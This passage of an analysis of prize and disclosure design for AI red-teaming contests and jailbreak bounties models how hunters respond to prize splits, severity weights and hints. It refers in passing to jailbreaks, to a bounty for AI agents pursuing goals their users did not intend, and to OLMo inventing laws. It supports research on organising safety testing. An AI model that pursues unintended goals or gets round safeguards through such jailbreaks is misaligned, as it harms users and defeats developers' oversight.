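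Splitting the money has a practical drawback that these models leave out. *Who Moved the Frontier?*, a November 2026 analysis of open contests with public scoreboards, points out that accounts are free, so one person with two strong results can submit them under two names and collect two prizes. Paying everyone except last place would reward anyone who opened a spare account, so an organiser that pays many ranks has to check who its entrants are. A first-finder prize avoids this problem because a second account can't claim the same flaw again. The same analysis warns that, when the best entry is public, a single prize rewards people who copy it and improve it slightly. Gray Swan's ban on sharing attacks during a contest guards against that.

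### Choosing finalists

An organiser that can judge ability in advance can also limit who competes. *When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a contest in which many people register and the organiser admits only the most able, telling them how able the best rejected person was. With linear costs, a single prize is best for any size of shortlist.

The size of the shortlist doesn't affect total effort. Finalists work harder because they know their rivals are good, and this exactly offsets the lost effort of the people left out. But in a very large field, admitting two finalists raises the best performance by a third compared with letting everyone compete. In the earlier example with ten participants, choosing the two who value winning most would raise the expected best effort from $4,500 to about $5,530 and leave the total at $8,182.

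Liu and colleagues tested what happens when the organiser judges ability badly. They replaced 40 per cent of each person's score with random noise, and a two-person final still beat an open contest for all three ability distributions they tried. They also found a case with few contestants where a longer shortlist does better.

This is harder to apply to a first-finder prize. In the model, more effort reliably produces a better result, but a skilled hunter can work for weeks and miss a flaw that someone else notices in an hour. *Parallel Search, Incentives and Problem Type*, a study of TopCoder software contests by Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, found that extra competitors often weaken each person's incentive to work but also widen the search for solutions, and that which effect is larger depends on the problem. If nobody knows what kind of attack will work, cutting the field to two loses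 most of the breadth of the search. Ability is also hard to judge in advance. A shortlist based on CVs would probably have excluded the Melbourne lawyer who was the top performer in Gray Swan's first contest.

A leaderboard event could combine broad participation with one large prize by opening the first round to everyone and then inviting the leaders to a final for that prize. The first-round scores would be better evidence of ability than CVs.

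### Participants who hate losing

So far participants have cared only about average winnings. Many people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Ryvkin and Wu (2026), in *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion*, assume that participants compare what they get with what they might have got. In their model, a chance P of winning a prize of size d, with nothing otherwise, is worth

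[P − θ × P × (1 − P)] × d,

where θ measures how strongly the person dislikes losing. For someone with θ = 0.5, a one-in-ten chance of $10,000 is worth $550, and a one-in-two chance of $2,000 is worth $750, although both pay $1,000 on average. Spreading the money over more winners makes the contest more attractive to this person at no extra cost.

For a person with θ = 2, the one-in-ten chance is worth minus $800. A contest has positive value for them only if their chance of winning is better than even, whatever the size of the prize, because a larger prize also makes losing hurt more. If many skilled people feel this way, a developer can't attract them to a first-finder bounty by raising the reward. A smaller guaranteed payment, such as a fee for a documented attempt, would be more likely to work.

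Ryvkin and Wu ask which prizes guarantee the most effort when the organiser knows only that costs don't fall as effort grows and roughly how productive participants are. The answer is equal prizes for everyone except the last-placed participant, who gets nothing if θ is 1 or less and a small prize if it is higher. With ten participants, a $10,000 fund and θ = 2, nine people would receive about $1,098 each and the last would receive $122. Each person would have a 97 per cent chance of taking part. Under strong loss aversion, the best plan always leaves some people out, so a fall in the number of entrants doesn't necessarily mean the prizes are badly designed.

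Even without loss aversion, equal prizes are best when participants are identical and have rising marginal costs. Loss aversion extends the result to linear costs, where otherwise any split that leaves last place unpaid does equally well. But the model assumes that everyone is equally able. In AI red-teaming, a few people are much better than the rest, so equal prizes would give them little reason to excel. A leaderboard could pay a modest equal sum to everyone above a published score and keep a separate top prize for the best.

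### Paying unequal participants unequally

When abilities differ, a single fixed prize encourages the best participants to put in less effort, because winning by a wide margin earns no more than winning narrowly. *Optimal Prizes for All-Pay Contests in Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing* (Luo, Kanhere and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a strong participant faces a weak one who has no useful ability half the time. A strong participant near the top of the ability scale works about 23 per cent less hard against this weak rival than against an equal.

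The proposed remedy is to publish a separate prize schedule for each person, with prizes that grow with the winner's effort. The weak participant's prize is larger than the strong one's for the same effort, by 6 per cent at the effort that someone 90 per cent of the way up the ability scale would choose and by 50 per cent at the effort that someone halfway up would choose. This keeps the weak participant in the running, so the strong one has to keep working. By the formulas in the paper, the organiser's profit, meaning total effort minus the cost of the prizes, is about three times what the best fixed prize would produce. Part of the gain comes from letting the prize grow with effort, which an organiser can do for everybody. Between two equally strong participants, this alone raises profit by a third.

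Paying people different amounts for the same finding is hard to defend in public, especially when the better hunter gets less. It also gives experienced hunters a reason to open new accounts and pose as beginners. The organiser also needs a good estimate of each person's ability before the contest starts.

Companies running first-finder bounties tend to do the opposite and pay proven hunters more for the same flaw, as OpenAI does with its loyalty bonus and GitHub with its higher rates for invited hunters. They do this because good hunters can take their skills to another company, which Luo and colleagues' model leaves out. Gray Swan comes closer to the model by paying newcomers for a first successful attack, but these payments are a separate category and don't change the main prizes.

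Skill divisions are a fairer way to get some of the same benefit, since everyone in a division competes under identical rules. *Motives, Gender, and Experience*, a study of 1,677 Topcoder coders in 38 matches, uses the boundary between the platform's divisions to confirm that coders try less hard against people of much higher ability. A leaderboard could include a beginners' division with its own prizes. A first-finder bounty has no natural equivalent, because the organiser pays whoever finds the flaw first.

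### When organisers compete for the same people

Organisers usually have to compete for participants. In the model in *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025), several organisers announce their prizes, then each participant picks one contest to enter. With linear costs, an organiser that wants to maximise total effort, the best individual effort or many combinations of the two should still offer a single prize, whatever the others do. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) also finds that the best design for a sole organiser remains best under competition.

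If the organiser instead wants to attract as many people as possible above some level of skill, it should give equal prizes to the first several places and nothing to the rest. Suppose one contest offers a single prize of $50,000 and another offers five of $10,000, each with nine other entrants. Someone who beats any given rival 95 per cent of the time expects about $31,500 from the first contest and $10,000 from the second, before accounting for effort. For someone who wins 80 per cent of the time, the figures are about $6,700 and $9,800. Splitting the money would therefore attract a larger number of capable people but lose the strongest entrants to the single-prize contest.

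A developer that wants to know whether anyone can break its model needs the most skilled attackers, so it should concentrate the money in a first-finder prize. A contest that collects a wide range of attacks needs many competent people and should spread its money over the top places. If two organisers with these different aims run events in the same month, both could attract the entrants they need without competing for the same people. Deng and colleagues assume that people enter only one contest, which is more realistic for a timed event than for a standing bounty that a hunter can pick up at any time.

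### Should entrants know what winning is worth to their rivals?

An organiser often knows more about its entrants than they know about each other. It can see registrations, past results and sometimes why people applied, and it could publish profiles that show who is likely to try hardest.

Boosey and colleagues prove that disclosing valuations reduces total effort on average in contests between individuals. If the two people who value winning at $9,000 and $5,000 don't know each other's valuations, they spend $4,050 and $1,250 respectively. If both know, the stronger one realises that the other will never spend more than $5,000. Both must then vary their effort unpredictably, because a rival who could guess it would narrowly beat it. The stronger one spends $2,500 on average. The weaker one makes no effort 44 per cent of the time and averages $1,389 overall. Total effort falls from $5,300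 to $3,889. The weaker one wins 28 per cent of the time, so the prize no longer always goes to the person who values it most.

Disclosure can also raise effort when the rivals are closely matched. Two people with valuations of $5,000 and $4,900 would together put in effort worth about $2,450 if neither knew the other's valuation and about $4,850 if both did. But the organiser has to set its disclosure policy before it knows who will enter, and over all possible pairs the losses from disclosure are larger than the gains. With n entrants whose valuations are spread evenly, disclosure lowers total effort by a fraction 1/(2n + 2), which is 17 per cent for two entrants and about 5 per cent for ten.

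In a large field the average loss is small, but once everyone knows the valuations, only the two contestants with the highest valuations make any effort. That would be a serious problem for a contest meant to collect attacks from people with different skills.

The result assumes that effort has linear costs, the entrant who exerts the most effort always wins, entrants care only about their average winnings, and everyone chooses their effort at the same time. Boosey and colleagues give the leaderboards on Kaggle and TopCoder as examples of full disclosure. A live red-teaming leaderboard fits the model less exactly, because it shows entrants' progress, which others can respond to during the contest. Still, an entrant who sees a few names far ahead learns roughly the information that should be hidden according to the model, and prizes for lower ranks give them a reason to continue. The organiser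 could also hide the names, or show each entrant only their own score and the cut-off for a prize.

A first-finder bounty usually reveals nothing about rivals, and on this evidence that is the better default. Announcing that a well-known professional team has joined might be good publicity, but everyone else then learns that a strong rival values the prize.

In Deng and colleagues' model, telling entrants how many rivals they have does not change expected effort. Earlier work that Boosey and colleagues review finds that announcing the number lowers total effort only if costs are concave, meaning each extra unit of effort costs less than the last. An organiser can therefore publish its registration count with little risk, unless many entrants face a large set-up cost and a low cost per attempt afterwards, as people running AI agents may.

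The advice also changes when people compete in teams. Boosey and colleagues study teams in which only the best member's effort counts and everyone on the winning team benefits, so each member is tempted to leave the work to someone else. Telling people how much their own teammates value winning always raises total effort, because the member who values it most then knows to do the work. Telling them about rival teams as well encourages more people to enter but can raise or lower effort, and is most likely to raise it when teams are large. Microsoft's LLMail-Inject averaged fewer than three people per team, so organisers of similar contests would do better to help teammates get to know each other and keep other teams' details private.

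## Should severity weights be revealed in advance?

An organiser sets the severity weights itself, so it can choose whether to reveal them, which it can't do with entrants' valuations. Keeping the weights secret can make entrants work harder on average under some conditions, but it shifts effort from the gravest flaws to milder ones. An organiser that mainly wants to learn of grave flaws should therefore usually publish its weights, though it may have good reasons to withhold some details.

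### When secrecy raises effort

Suppose a severity weight multiplies the prize in a contest, and that the weight is either 1 or 4, with equal chance. The organiser knows which it is, and the two identical entrants know only the odds. They compete in a Tullock contest, so each one's chance of winning is their share of the total effort. Let s be the weight, x one entrant's effort, and x²/8 the cost of that effort (the 8 keeps the numbers simple). Four steps show how hard they work:

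1. When both entrants make the same effort x, a little more effort raises a person's chance of winning at a rate of 1/(4x).
2. Since winning is worth s, that extra chance is worth s/(4x).
3. The extra effort costs x/4.
4. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so x² = s, and x = √s.

If the organiser reveals the weight, effort is 1 when the weight is 1 and 2 when it is 4, an average of 1.5. If it hides the weight, both entrants respond to the average weight of 2.5, and effort is √2.5, or about 1.58.

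Hiding severity weights raises average effort when the cost of effort is convex. If the cost of effort x grows as x^a, effort grows as s^(1/a), where s is the severity weight. With a = 2, a weight four times as large only doubles effort, so the organiser loses more effort by revealing that a weight is low than it gains by revealing that it is high. The same holds for any a above 1. When costs are concave (a is between a half and 1), effort rises more than proportionally with the weight, so revealing it raises average effort. With linear costs, average effort is the same either way.

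The all-pay contest leads to the same conclusion. Two equal entrants who know the weight choose their effort at random, and each one's spending on it is equally likely to be any amount from zero to the full value of winning. Average spending therefore rises in proportion to the weight, but if costs are convex, each extra dollar spent produces less effort than the last.

Similar results hold for other information an organiser could withhold. *Outcome Disclosure and Temporal Refinement in Multi-Battle Team Contests* (2026) examines whether an organiser should announce the results of earlier rounds between two teams. Announcing them raises the stakes of some later rounds and lowers those of others, without changing the average. Withholding them produces at least as much effort as announcing them if costs are convex, and the reverse holds if costs are concave. Chen, Jiang and Knyazev (2015),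 in *On Disclosure Policies in All-pay Auctions with Stochastic Entry*, reach the same conclusion about disclosing the number of entrants. The earlier work that Boosey and colleagues reviewed supports the opposite conclusion, so publishing a registration count may be riskier than it seemed.

Secrecy therefore suits a crowd of evening hunters, whose costs are probably convex, but gains little or nothing with people running AI agents.

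### Where the effort goes

Average effort counts an hour spent on a trivial flaw the same as an hour spent on a grave one. Multiplying each effort by its severity weight corrects for this. In the example, revealing the weight gives (1 × 1 + 4 × 2)/2 = 4.5, and hiding it gives 2.5 × 1.58 = 3.95. The best policy is now to reveal the weight instead of hiding it, even though the entrants are the same.

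The table repeats the calculation for other costs, scaled so that a weight of 1 always produces an effort of 1.

| How the cost of effort grows | Average effort, revealed | Average effort, hidden | Severity-weighted effort, revealed | Severity-weighted effort, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex (as x²) | 1.50 | 1.58 | 4.50 | 3.95 |
| Linear (as x) | 2.50 | 2.50 | 8.50 | 6.25 |
| Concave (as x^0.8) | 3.33 | 3.14 | 11.81 | 7.86 |

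Revealing the weight gives more severity-weighted effort in every row. Even with convex costs, an organiser can prefer revealing it without valuing severe flaws very highly. In the first row, revealing is better if the organiser values an hour spent on the severe flaw at more than about 1.4 times an hour spent on the mild one. Hiding the weight suits only an organiser that values the two almost equally, such as one collecting a large volume of attacks to train on.

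Most organisers also use several weights at once, which strengthens the case for publishing them. Suppose one contest offers separate prizes for two types of flaw, with weights of 1 and 4, and each entrant's cost depends on their total effort. If the organiser publishes the weights, each entrant puts 0.45 units of effort into the mild type and 1.79 into the severe one. If it hides which type has which weight, they put 1.12 into each type. Total effort is 2.24 either way, even though costs are convex, but severity-weighted effort is 7.60 with published weights and 5.59 without.

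An organiser that wants to keep severity weights secret has to commit to doing so before it knows them. If it announces high weights and stays silent about low ones, entrants will soon realise that silence means a low weight, and the effect will be the same as revealing every weight.

### When a weight is worth more to some entrants

The analysis so far has assumed that the weight is worth the same to both entrants. In practice, if an organiser announces that biology flaws carry the top weight, a biologist gains more than a web security specialist, and everyone can see that the biologist is the favourite.

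Suppose two entrants compete in an all-pay contest with linear costs. Winning is worth either 1 or 4 to each, with equal and independent chances, and neither knows their own value or the other's. If the organiser reveals nothing, both expect winning to be worth 2.5, and total effort averages 2.5. If the organiser publicly reveals both values, total effort averages 1 when both are low and 4 when both are high, but only 0.625 when they differ, because the weaker entrant often makes no effort and the stronger one can try less hard. The overall average falls to 1.56.

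The loss comes entirely from cases where the values differ. More generally, the best public announcements in this kind of contest leave everyone believing that the entrants have equal prospects, and saying nothing achieves that. Private hints to each entrant can raise effort further if good news for one makes good news for the other slightly more likely, and if the hints never reveal the exact values when these differ. Few organisers could use private hints, because hunters talk to each other, and giving them different hints about the same prize would look like favouritism.

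Boosey and colleagues proved that secrecy also does better on average when each entrant's value is known only to that entrant. *Disclosure policy in a multi-prize all-pay auction with stochastic abilities* (Fu, Jiao and Lu, 2014) extends this result to contests with several equal prizes. It also shows that entrants' average gains are the same under either policy, so secrecy shouldn't put people off entering.

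That model allows only full disclosure or none. Zhang and Zhou, in *Information Disclosure in Contests* (2014), also allow partial disclosure. They study a Tullock contest with linear costs between two people, A and B. Everybody knows how much A values winning, but B's valuation is private. The organiser wants to maximise total effort, and it chooses in advance what it will announce about B's valuation, which can be vague but can't be a lie.

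If B's valuation can take only two values, the organiser should reveal it when A's valuation is higher than the geometric mean of those values, and otherwise say nothing. It never needs a partial announcement. Suppose winning is worth $1,000 or $4,000 to B, with equal chance, so the geometric mean is $2,000. Revealing B's valuation raises total effort from $1,174 to $1,232 if A's valuation is $3,000, but lowers it from $871 to $845 if A's is $1,500. This is because people work hardest when they are evenly matched, and a weak A who learns that B is strong tries less hard.

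When a contestant's valuation can take three or more values, disclosing it partially can produce more total effort than disclosing everything or nothing. In Zhang and Zhou's example, A's valuation is 2.5 and B's is 1, 4 or 9 with equal chance. The organiser sends one message when B's valuation is 1 and another when it is 4. When B's valuation is 9, the organiser picks between the two at random, sending the first 67 per cent of the time. A therefore never knows for certain whether B's valuation is 9. Total effort is 1.447, compared with 1.432 under no disclosure and 1.403 under full disclosure.

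The gain over silence is about 1 per cent, which would hardly justify adding a lottery to a contest's rules. A simpler policy may be more useful. When A is fairly strong, it is best to reveal B's valuation unless it is one of the two highest, and then to say only that it is one of those two. An organiser could similarly merge the top two tiers of its price list, though the model supports this only by analogy, because it deals with disclosing a person's valuation. *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences* (Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky, 2022) extends the result to a wide class of problems in which one party chooses what to reveal to another. In these problems, an organiser never needs to combine more than two possibilities in one message, and hiding everything is almost never best when there are three or more possibilities.

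*Optimal information disclosure in competing contests with budget constrained players* (Antsygina, 2026) models organisers who compete for the same people. Each entrant divides a fixed amount of effort between two contests, and entrants don't know the value of the prize in one of them. That contest's organiser commits to a public disclosure rule to attract as much effort as possible. The best rule can reveal some information, and there is often more than one best rule. The more effort entrants have available, the less reason the organiser has to share information, because entrants move their effort to whichever contest seems to offer the larger prize. Without a rival contest, an increase in entrants' available effort can make sharing either more or less attractive.

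In this model, an organiser competing for full-time hunters has less reason to reveal its prize than one competing for people with a few free evenings. But all the models in this group measure success by total effort, so they support secrecy less strongly when an organiser cares where the effort goes.

### Why hunters want to see the scale

A published scale also lets hunters check whether an organiser has paid them fairly. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (August 2026) complain that the biology bounties run by OpenAI and Anthropic grade reports "against an unseen rubric". Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety research nonprofit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. They argue that developers have a reason to understate severity, because developers like to advertise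 that their models withstood outside testing. They add that a flaw one developer considers top severity may barely interest another.

Their evidence is mostly their own experience. Gleave says developers still dispute the severity of FAR.AI's findings, even though it has contacts at many of them. Neither author counts the reports that developers have downgraded, and outsiders would struggle to do so while the scales and decisions stay private. The complaint also applies less to Anthropic, which gave participants sample questions with their scoring guides in later rounds of its bounty, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

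If hunters suspect that an organiser will understate severity, fewer of them may enter, even if the organiser grades honestly. Suppose a bounty pays $7,500 for a high-severity flaw and $2,000 for a medium one, and hunters think there is a 30 per cent chance that the organiser will mark a high-severity flaw down to medium. The $7,500 prize is then worth only $5,850 to them, and for a given chance of winning, the highest search cost at which they will enter falls by 22 per cent. The organiser could win back the lost hunters by raising the prize, but publishing a severity scale that hunters can check would be cheaper.

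The temptation to downgrade findings is strongest in a bounty, where each lower rating saves the developer money. If a contest's organizer has promised to pay out the whole prize fund, scoring everyone harshly saves nothing, although the developer may still want its model to look good.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert in the field to tell whether a finding qualifies as high severity. They also want an independent expert to hear appeals. A company could overrule that expert only with its leaders' approval and would have to include such cases in published statistics, so that repeatedly undergrading findings would damage its reputation.

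Public scales also help settle disputes between companies and governments. Two weeks after the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that the severity of the flaw was still in dispute. There was no agreed scale to settle it, and Anthropic's draft is meant to provide one.

### How people aim at a published score

The main argument against publishing severity weights is that people will work towards the score instead of the harm it stands for. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) models this for AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models. A designer publishes a weight for each test item, and a lab decides how much effort to put into improving each one. The lab dislikes risk, and its scores depend partly on luck. The same model can describe an organiser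 publishing severity weights and a hunter choosing what to look for.

In the simplest case, a hunter's effort on each item equals the item's weight divided by its difficulty. Suppose a variation on a known jailbreak does 1 unit of harm, while a new method does 4 units and is four times as hard to work on. If both have a weight of 1, the hunter puts 1 unit of effort into the variation and 0.25 into the new method. If the weights are 1 and 4, matching the harm, the hunter puts 1 unit into each. Equal weights are wrong here because they don't match the harm, and hiding them would not fix that.

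Luck changes the best weights. If m is how far the hunter's results respond to the weight, ρ how much the hunter dislikes risk, σ how much luck affects the result, and h the harm, the best weight is

h × m / (m + ρσ).

Without luck, the best weight equals the harm h, so the organiser should publish weights equal to the harm. If ρσ is 0.25 for both types, the best weight is 0.8 for the variation and 2 for the new method, so the new method's weight is 2.5 times the variation's instead of four times. Luck reduces the weight on the new method more because it is more difficult, and hunters working on it bear more risk for each unit of progress. These weights take that burden into account, and an organiser that ignored it would choose higher ones.

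Haupt and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) was the cheapest way to improve on half of a set of widely used benchmark questions, while more pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) was cheapest for only 14 per cent. Weighting every question equally would therefore push labs towards fine-tuning, regardless of the questions' value. Flat prizes like those in Gray Swan's 2025 contest are similarly likely to push hunters towards easy breaks.

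Weights can also fail because meeting the criteria is easier than demonstrating the harm. *Misalignment Bounty* (2025) describes a contest for examples of AI agents pursuing goals their users didn't intend. Entrants submitted a prompt and a software environment. The organisers ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 in each environment, screened the logs with an AI judge, and reviewed all the examples themselves. They acknowledge that entrants could refine a submission until it passed, which is different from finding an agent that misbehaves unprompted. Organisers shouldn't use entries tuned to the criteria to estimate how often something goes wrong in ordinary use.

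A detailed scale can also help attackers. In biology, a scoring guide that specified exactly what a dangerous answer must contain would be partly a set of instructions. Even a less specific scale shows which kinds of harm the developer fears most. This is a reason to keep the details of the most dangerous categories private, but it is little reason to withhold the prize for each tier or a general description of what belongs in it.

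### A tier added on the second day

At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, the organiser of one contest worked out its severity weights as it went. For a pool of $10,000, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They had to show that the model fell short of its model card, which describes what it can do and how safely. The *Rubric* from AI Village, the group that hosted the event, graded each report on whether it showed a violation of the card, whether published tests already covered the problem, and how good the evidence was, but it didn't set a price for each grade.

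*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), co-written by some of the judges, reports that most participants began by sending in single prompts that produced a harmful answer. The judges wanted evidence of systematic failure, and changed the rules twice on the first day. They first introduced a $50 bounty for an interesting single prompt and a $500 bounty for a systematic flaw. So many single-prompt jailbreaks then arrived that, by the end of the day, the judges had removed them from the $50 tier and would pay for a jailbreak only if it showed a more general failure.

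The payouts made the flood of reports predictable. The winner of the prize for best single submission, writing for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recalls that judges asked for 20 different prompts before a report could reach the higher tier. Twenty accepted single-prompt reports would have paid $1,000, twice as much as one systematic report with 20 prompts, and would have needed no statistics.

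The winner remembers the organisers adding the harder tier on the second day, when they updated the instructions, and found it confusing at first. After a talk with an organiser made clear what they valued, the winner stopped trying to jailbreak the model and started looking for claims on its model card that didn't hold up. This led to the contest's best submission, which showed that OLMo would give legal advice and invent laws. The Allen Institute then changed the card.

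McGregor and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a security engineer was annoyed when the judges rejected single prompts and again when they stopped paying for single jailbreaks. He later won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus, and earned $2,350 in total. The judges believe he would not have persisted without the early $50 payments, or reached the higher standard without the rule change. Their view of one participant is weak evidence, but it supports keeping a small prize for beginners, with a limit on how many each person can claim.

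Both people would probably have got there sooner if the organisers had published the two tiers at the start. But they could hardly have done so, because they had planned the event in three months and learned what to ask for from the first reports. They would have learned the same thing from a small trial run, with less burden on participants. An organiser that has to change its weights midway can reduce the unfairness by paying the old rates for work already under way, or by topping up earlier awards, as OpenAI did when it raised its security bounties.

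Changing the instructions changes the prices, and the new wording may also influence what people look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) examines this question using past exercises and simulations.

### Publishing the scale and withholding the questions

OpenAI published much more in August 2025, when it invited people to find new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (2025), hosted on the competition platform Kaggle, offered ten prizes of $50,000. Each team could submit up to five findings, and judges would score each finding from 0 to 10 on five criteria, which Infosecurity Magazine (2025) also described when the contest opened. The rules gave examples for five levels of each criterion:

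| Criterion | Example of a 2 | Example of a 5 | Example of a 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | Moderate harm, such as loss of unimportant data | Serious harm, such as exposure of sensitive personal data | Catastrophe |
| Breadth of harm | Thousands of people | Millions of people | Billions of people |
| Novelty | Known elements in a new context | A substantially new route | A new class of vulnerability |
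| Reproducibility | A fragile script | A full script with clear instructions | An automatic demonstration that covers variations |
| Methodological insight | Systematic probing | A strategy with several phases and measurements | A general tool that advances red-teaming |

Judges also scored the clarity of the report and, if the team supplied any, the quality of its code.

These criteria reward good research at least as much as the discovery of harm. Severity and breadth account for only 20 of the 50 points available for each finding. Suppose a team uses a simple variation on a known trick to expose the sensitive data of millions of people, with a fragile script and little analysis. It might score 5 + 5 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 14. Another team might find a minor annoyance that affects almost nobody, but by a substantially new route, with a fully automatic demonstration and a careful strategy, and score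 1 + 1 + 5 + 10 + 5 = 22. The second finding would win if judges simply added up the scores.

The scales also compress large differences. A flaw that affects billions of people scores five times as much for breadth as one that affects thousands, though it affects about a million times as many people. OpenAI said it wanted to find problems nobody had reported and to help build safety tools and benchmarks, so the emphasis on novelty and method made sense. A developer that wanted early warning of the worst harms would have to give severity much more weight. Publishing the criteria let teams see which of these aims they were serving.

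The contest also limited the abuses that weights encourage. Each team could submit at most five findings, which gave people a reason to choose their best work instead of sending in dozens of variations, as participants had at DEF CON. Four of the seven judges came from outside OpenAI, which made it harder for the company to play down a damaging result. MCML, the Munich machine-learning centre where one successful entrant worked, reported over 5,900 participants and more than 600 ranked entries in its announcement *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). Many people were evidently willing to compete under a detailed public scale, but there was no comparable contest with a secret scale to show whether secrecy would have made their work better or worse.

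Organisers can publish a general severity scale with examples, so that hunters know what kind of finding pays, and still withhold the questions they will use to test a jailbreak. Keeping those questions secret makes the test more informative. If a method works on a share g of all forbidden questions, its chance of passing k questions that its author has never seen is g^k. A method that works on 80 per cent of questions has a 33 per cent chance of passing five unseen ones and an 11 per cent chance of passing ten. Hunters who know the questions can adjust the method until it passes all of them, and passing is then weak evidence that the method is universal. Organisers can let people practise on separate sample questions with scoring guides, as Anthropic's programme does.

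How much to reveal about the questions' subjects depends on who is searching. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares announcing what will be on an exam with telling drivers where the police are. He concludes that incentives should be concentrated for people who find the desired behavior difficult, so students who struggle to learn should be told exactly what the test requires.

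Suppose an organiser will test two areas out of ten and pay $1,000 for a success in each, and ignore the risk that a search fails. If the organiser names the two areas, anyone who can search an area for less than $1,000 will search both. If it names none, each area has a one-in-five chance of being tested, so a success there is worth $200 on average. A hobbyist who can search an area for $150 will then cover all ten, but a consultant who needs $500 won't take part. An organiser that relies on expensive specialists should name the areas, while one with a large crowd of cheap searchers, or of people running AI agents, can get wider coverage by not naming them.

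Hiding which type of flaw pays more can also spread effort more evenly. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study a worker with two tasks who alone knows which is easier and will concentrate on it if allowed. Suppose a hunter has ten hours and two types of flaw to look for. One pays $400 for each unit of progress and the other $100, but the organiser won't say which. The hunter makes one unit of progress an hour on one type and 1.2 on the other. Spending all ten hours on the faster type earns either $4,800 or $1,200, an average of $3,000. Splitting the time equally earns either $2,900 or $2,600, an average of $2,750. A hunter who dislikes risk may well prefer to split despite the lower average.

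Secrecy works only on people who dislike risk, and the added uncertainty makes the contest less attractive to them. Ederer and colleagues find settings in which secrecy is still worthwhile. These probably include contests meant to test a model broadly, where the organiser doesn't want everyone to search for the same type of flaw. If the organiser published the prices, the hunter in the example would spend all ten hours on the $400 type, which would suit a developer worried mainly about that type.

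An organiser that keeps its weights secret can still show that it didn't change them to save money. It can give the complete scale to an independent referee before the contest starts, let the referee hear disputes, and publish the scale after the contest ends. In a standing bounty, which has no end date, it could publish each finding's score and the reasons for that score after fixing the flaw.

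## What should be said about weaknesses already known?

A severity scale shows hunters what a flaw would be worth. An organiser has usually tested its product before inviting outsiders, so it can also tell hunters where flaws are likely to be. That advice can help them find more flaws or lead them all to search in the same place, depending largely on the prizes.

### Two hunters and two areas

Suppose two hunters each have time to search one of two areas of a product. The soft area has a 0.8 chance of containing a flaw, and the hard area has a 0.3 chance. Anyone who searches an area finds its flaw if there is one. The prize for each flaw is 1, and hunters who find the same flaw share it.

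If the hunters can't tell the areas apart, they give each area a 0.55 chance of holding a flaw. A hunter alone in an area expects to win 0.55, and one who shares an area expects half that, so they do best to spread out. The organiser then learns of 1.1 flaws on average.

Now suppose the organiser truthfully announces which area is soft. A hunter expects 0.4 from sharing the soft area but only 0.3 from searching the hard area alone, so both search the soft area. The organiser then learns of 0.8 flaws on average, which is more than a quarter below what it would have learned without the announcement.

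The organiser can undo this by changing the prizes. If the hard area pays more than 4/3, a hunter working there alone expects to earn more than 0.4 and prefers that to sharing the soft area. Cutting the soft area's prize to less than 0.75 has the same effect.

| What the organiser does | What the hunters do | Flaws found, on average | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Split up by arrangement | 1.1 | 1.1 |
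| Says nothing | Each pick an area at random | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| Names the soft area | Both search the soft area | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Names the soft area and pays just over 4/3 in the hard one | Split up by arrangement | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Names the soft area and pays just under 0.75 there | Split up by arrangement | 1.1 | 0.9 |

An organiser therefore needs to set prizes and disclosure policy together. Cutting the prize for the soft area is cheaper, but it would keep out some hunters with high search costs. The example does not include such hunters.

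Hunters who can't arrange to split up will often search the same area. If they know nothing and pick at random, this happens half the time, and the organiser does barely better than if it had named the soft area. Prizes alone don't solve this. If the hard area pays 1.4 and neither hunter knows where the other is going, each searches the soft area 97 per cent of the time in equilibrium, and the organiser learns of only 0.82 flaws on average. Changing the hard area's prize can raise that to 0.88 at most, with a prize of about 2. To learn of all 1.1, the organiser also has to suggest who should search where. When the hard area's prize is above 4/3, each hunter gains by following the suggestion if the other does.

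Crowding also depends on how many hunters there are and how reliably they find flaws. A third hunter would expect only 0.27 from joining the other two in the soft area, so they would choose the hard one even if prizes stayed the same. If each search finds an existing flaw only half the time, two hunters in the soft area find 0.6 flaws on average, compared with 0.55 if they split up, so the organiser benefits from the crowd that its announcement attracts. In this example, splitting up is better only if each search finds an existing flaw more than 62.5 per cent of the time.

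### Hunters with different clues

Real hunters also have information of their own about where to look. Bavly, Heller and Schreiber (2022), in *Social Welfare in Search Games with Asymmetric Information*, study any number of people who search for one hidden prize, each with a different clue about where it is. They show that some equilibrium produces as much value as any plan could, given what people know, if two conditions hold:

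- Everyone ranks the possible places in the same order as the organiser does, taking into account both the chance of a find and its value.
- Everyone would rather search any place alone than share another place or leave some of their time unused.

The same reasoning applies if the two-area example has two flaws instead of one. Naming the soft area breaks the second condition, because sharing that area is worth more than having the hard one to oneself. Raising the hard area's prize above 4/3 restores the condition.

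The rule for duplicates also affects where hunters search. They crowd into the soft area because each joint finder expects half the prize. If each received less than 37.5 per cent, they would prefer to split up, even with the headline prizes unchanged. Paying every duplicate in full would make crowding worse.

The best place for a bonus is sometimes an area that hunters already search. Bavly and colleagues give an example in which a single flaw is in one of four areas, with a chance of 44 per cent for A, 21 per cent for B, 20 per cent for C and 15 per cent for D. One hunter knows whether the flaw is in A. The other knows which pair of areas contains it, A and B or C and D. Each can search one area, and they share the reward if both find the flaw.

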